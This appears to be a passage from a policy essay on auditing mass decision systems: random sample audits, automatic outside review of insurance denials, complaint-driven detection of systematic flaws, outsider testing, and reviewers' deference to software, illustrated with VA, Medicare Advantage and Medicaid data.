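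One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review office. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the board used the programme to reassure Congress. The board based its published accuracy rate on the reviewers' findings, so every error they recorded made it look worse. The rate stayed between 91% and 95% for over a decade, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. But when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had found free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

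That does not mean three-quarters of all the approved decisions were wrong, for the same reason that a reversal rate is not an error rate. The court also often sends a case back because the board explained its decision badly, and the veteran may still lose the second time. But the reviewers had read these particular decisions and found nothing to correct, which suggests that their standard was too lenient.

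The accuracy rate was also steady. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* notes that in 2018 the board decided 85,288 cases, 62% more than the year before, and still reported 94% accuracy.

Some of the weaknesses remained after the research. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony by Congress's auditors, describes reviewers who record only errors they consider "undebatable", and only if the chief and most of the team agree. The judge may ignore the finding, and the board doesn't check whether anyone corrected the decision. The board had also lost the original data for two of the four years of accuracy rates the auditors examined.

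Mashaw had seen much the same at the Social Security Administration in 1980. Reviewers there noted only fairly clear errors, noted them too late to correct wrongly granted claims, and did not send them back to the judge responsible. He blamed politics, saying that the judges were too powerful to supervise closely and that Congress would not pay for more review.

### What a random audit can measure

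The board's sampling method was much better than its definition of an error. In 2022 reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from its newer appeals process, or 8.1%. From this sample, GAO could estimate that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions in that process contained an error before any corrections.

The number of decisions an audit must examine depends mainly on how precise the answer has to be:

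n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

To estimate an error rate, auditors need a random sample of 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e² decisions, where p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the figure for 95% confidence. If they expect an error rate of about 5% and want to estimate it to within one percentage point, they need 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 decisions. They need about the same number whether the system made 100,000 decisions or 50 million. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many sampled decisions.

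An audit of this size corrects few errors. If a system makes a million decisions and 5% are wrong, the auditors will find about 91 of the 50,000 errors. Appeals that catch only 4% of them would correct 2,000. However, the audit shows roughly how many errors there are, which appeals can't. If the sample includes approvals as well as refusals, the audit also detects errors in people's favour, which hardly anyone reports.

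Audits can also compare groups if auditors draw enough decisions from each. With 1,825 decisions from each of two groups, they could measure the difference between error rates of 5% and 7% to within about one and a half percentage points. A single sample of 1,825 drawn from all customers would include only about 37 members of a group that makes up 2% of customers, too few for this comparison.

### Review that happens by rule

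Automatic review, unlike an audit, is supposed to correct any error in each decision it covers. Medicare Advantage requires it for denials that insurers uphold on appeal, but Medicaid plans run by private insurers have no such rule.

The HHS Office of Inspector General thinks the rule makes insurers more careful. Its report *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 82% of appealed denials in 2019, while the Medicaid insurers it studied reversed 36%. An insurer that expects an outside check has a reason to look properly the first time, which the report calls a "sentinel effect". The independent reviewers overturned only 9% of the denials that reached them, as one would expect if insurers had already reversed most of the bad ones.

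But the two programmes differ in their patients, their rules and the services they cover. KFF's 2025 figures also contain exceptions in both directions. UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid, where no outsider would check its decisions, while Kaiser reversed only 40% in Medicare Advantage, where an outsider would. The sentinel effect may well be real, but these comparisons can't show how large it is.

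Someone still has to make the first appeal before independent reviewers see a denial. Patients or doctors appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019, and insurers upheld 18% of the denials appealed. So out of every 1,000 denials, about 14 reached the independent reviewers, who overturned about one. An insurer can issue a careless denial and look more closely only if someone appeals.

Automatic review seems to matter a great deal at the second step, though. Fourteen of the 37 states in the inspector general's study let Medicaid patients ask for an outside medical review after losing an appeal. Patients asked for one in only 5% of upheld denials, and the reviewers overturned 46% of those. At those rates, 1,000 upheld denials led to 50 reviews and 23 reversals. If the states had forwarded all 1,000 and the reviewers had overturned 9%, the rate in Medicare Advantage, 90 patients would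 have won.

That is about four times as many corrections from 20 times as many reviews. The true gain could be larger, since Medicaid insurers reverse fewer denials themselves and may leave more bad ones for outside reviewers to find. The inspector general recommended making these reviews automatic in every state. The federal agency in charge, CMS, did not say whether it agreed.

A stricter rule could require a second review of every denial, even without an appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers issued 4.1 million denials in 2024. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 680,000 hours a year, or roughly 380 full-time staff. An industry that decides 53 million requests a year can afford that. But it is much harder for a law to make reviewers read the file than to require a review. If they spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, as Cigna's doctors did, the reviews would take less than 1,400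 hours.

### When one complaint could be enough

Appeals have an advantage over audits because everyone affected by a flaw can report it. Suppose a systematic error harms 300 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of complaining. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. An audit of 1,825 decisions out of a million would probably miss the flaw.

| People harmed by the flaw | Chance of at least one complaint | Chance that the audit includes at least one case |
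|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 5% |
| 300 | 95% | 42% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | Over 99% |

Even when the audit includes a case, one wrong decision among 1,825 may look like an isolated mistake. This is a good argument for keeping appeals, and it shows that an organisation can learn about a flaw even when the appeal rate is low.

However, the 95% figure assumes that people decide independently whether to complain. Suppose all 300 receive the same letter, which has a three-in-four chance of being so confusing that nobody complains. If the letter is clear, each person has a 4% chance of complaining. Each person's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance of at least one complaint falls to about 25%.

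Someone must also work out what caused the error. If staff trace only one in ten complaints back to its cause, the chance that they find this flaw drops from 95% to 26%. Tracing is hard because each reviewer sees few of the complaints. The flaw produces three complaints on average, and if a company divides its appeals at random among 50 reviewers, the chance that any reviewer handles at least two of the three is about 6%. Each reviewer may therefore correct one decision without learning that a colleague has corrected a similar one.

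Finally, the organisation has to reopen the other cases with the same flaw. If people complained about three of 300 flawed decisions, reopening all 300 can raise the catch rate for that flaw from 1% to 100%. The testing contractor in Massachusetts did this after a school district reported three essays, but Australia's benefits department did not, despite hundreds of tribunal rulings.

To reopen similar cases, an organisation needs to have kept the data and the software version behind each decision. It can then correct the flaw, rerun the old cases and have someone examine those that come out differently. This is fairly simple when the flaw is a written rule, such as averaging a year's income. But a trained model may undervalue a certain kind of applicant without any rule that staff could find. Staff would have to find a correction before they could tell whose cases to reopen.

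A duty to reopen cases could also make the first appeal harder to win. If only a $500 claim is at stake, an insurer may pay it to save trouble. If losing means reopening 300 similar claims, $150,000 is at stake, and the insurer has a reason to fight the appeal or to pay that one patient before anybody rules on it. It helps if an outside body sees the results of many appeals. One state told the inspector general that its outside medical reviews had shown which of the insurers' medical criteria often led to reversals, so it could address those criteria directly.

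### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders can also look for flaws without waiting for anyone to be harmed. They can submit cases whose right answer they know, as Bechtold and colleagues did by uploading videos to YouTube, or pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's age. If the result changes when only the age differs, the testers have found an effect of age that a single applicant could hardly discover.

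These tests are good at showing that a flaw exists, but they don't reliably show how many people it affects, because the testers choose the cases. They also work better on some systems than others. Anyone can upload a video, but a researcher can't easily invent a patient's medical history or a tenant's credit record. A company may also ban test accounts, or recognise them and treat them better than real customers.

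An official body with the power to demand files avoids most of these problems. When the inspector general's doctors read 250 real Medicare Advantage denials from 2019, they didn't have to imitate patients or rely on the insurers' definition of an error. The veterans' board, by contrast, chose the definition, applied it and published the result itself.

### What the file leaves out

An auditor who reads the same file as the software can make the same mistake. Monica Douglas's screening record showed an eviction but not that her landlord had wanted the apartment for a relative, a fact she supplied in her appeal. Unless the department asked employers, only the people affected by Robodebt could say with any confidence which weeks they had worked.

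Audits that rely on files will tend to miss errors when the files are incomplete, for instance when a patient's doctor has a test result that never reached the insurer.

To learn what the files leave out, auditors could interview some of the people in the sample, as the FTC's researchers did in the study of credit reports. Interviews cost far more than reading files, but auditors could read 1,825 cases and interview people in only 200 of them to estimate how much is missing. People may refuse to take part, and some will be mistaken or lie, so auditors would still have to check what they say.

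Henry Friendly, a federal judge, proposed in 1975 that officials who decide large numbers of claims should gather the facts themselves instead of waiting for the two sides to present them. An automated system could do the same by asking an applicant about an old eviction before counting it against her. That would prevent some errors that would otherwise need an appeal to correct.

### Reviewers who agree with the machine

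All these checks except some outside tests depend on a person willing to disagree with the software. Reviewers have several reasons to agree with it. Its answer is already on the screen, may come with a precise-looking score, and is usually right. Overruling it often means writing an explanation, while agreeing takes one click. In Michigan, nearly half of the fraud findings that involved staff were still wrong.

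Reviewers' deference to the software damages an audit even more than it damages an appeal. Suppose 91 of the 1,825 decisions in a sample are wrong, but the reviewers side with the software in four out of five of those cases and report only 18 errors. The company can then announce an error rate of 1%, give or take half a point, when the true rate is 5%. A larger sample would narrow that margin without correcting the estimate.

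One protection is to have reviewers decide each case before they see what the software decided. Another is to mix in decisions known to be wrong. If reviewers spot 40 of 100 planted errors and find errors in 2% of the real decisions, the true error rate is probably nearer 5%, assuming the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The same test would work for staff who handle appeals. Under Colorado's new law, reviewers may not simply default to the software's output, and planted errors are one of the few ways to find out whether they do.

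Neither method helps if the reviewers make the same mistake as the software. Doctors who apply an insurer's unlawful rule will reach the unlawful decision on their own, and they will also miss planted errors of that kind.

### Using complaints to aim an audit

Complaints are better than audits for finding where errors are likely, but audits give a better estimate of how common those errors are. A company could record the reason for every reversal, along with the rule or model version behind the original decision. When reversals cluster around one rule, it could draw a random sample of the unappealed decisions made under that rule. Suppose there are 3,000 of these and reviewers read 60. If 45 are wrong, the company should reopen all 3,000, but if only two are wrong, it can probably leave the rest to individual appeals.

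An audit can also show where complaints are missing. If it finds that one group of customers has as many wrong denials as another but files a quarter as many appeals, the company knows whom to contact and how much extra weight to give that group's complaints.

Every company still needs some purely random checks, because an audit that only follows complaints misses the errors nobody complains about. Regulators often skip these checks. Only 13 of the 37 states in the inspector general's study regularly read a sample of Medicaid denials. Several of those 13 states found that insurers had wrongly refused care, including drug treatment and health screening for children.

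An organisation that uses both kinds of check may still not change. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that accurate decisions require both outside pressure and good internal management. Medicare Advantage has had sample audits and automatic outside review for years. The HHS Office of Inspector General notes that CMS faulted more than half of the insurers' contracts it audited in 2015 for wrongly denying requests. Four years later, 13% of the denials that the Office's doctors read should still have been approvals.
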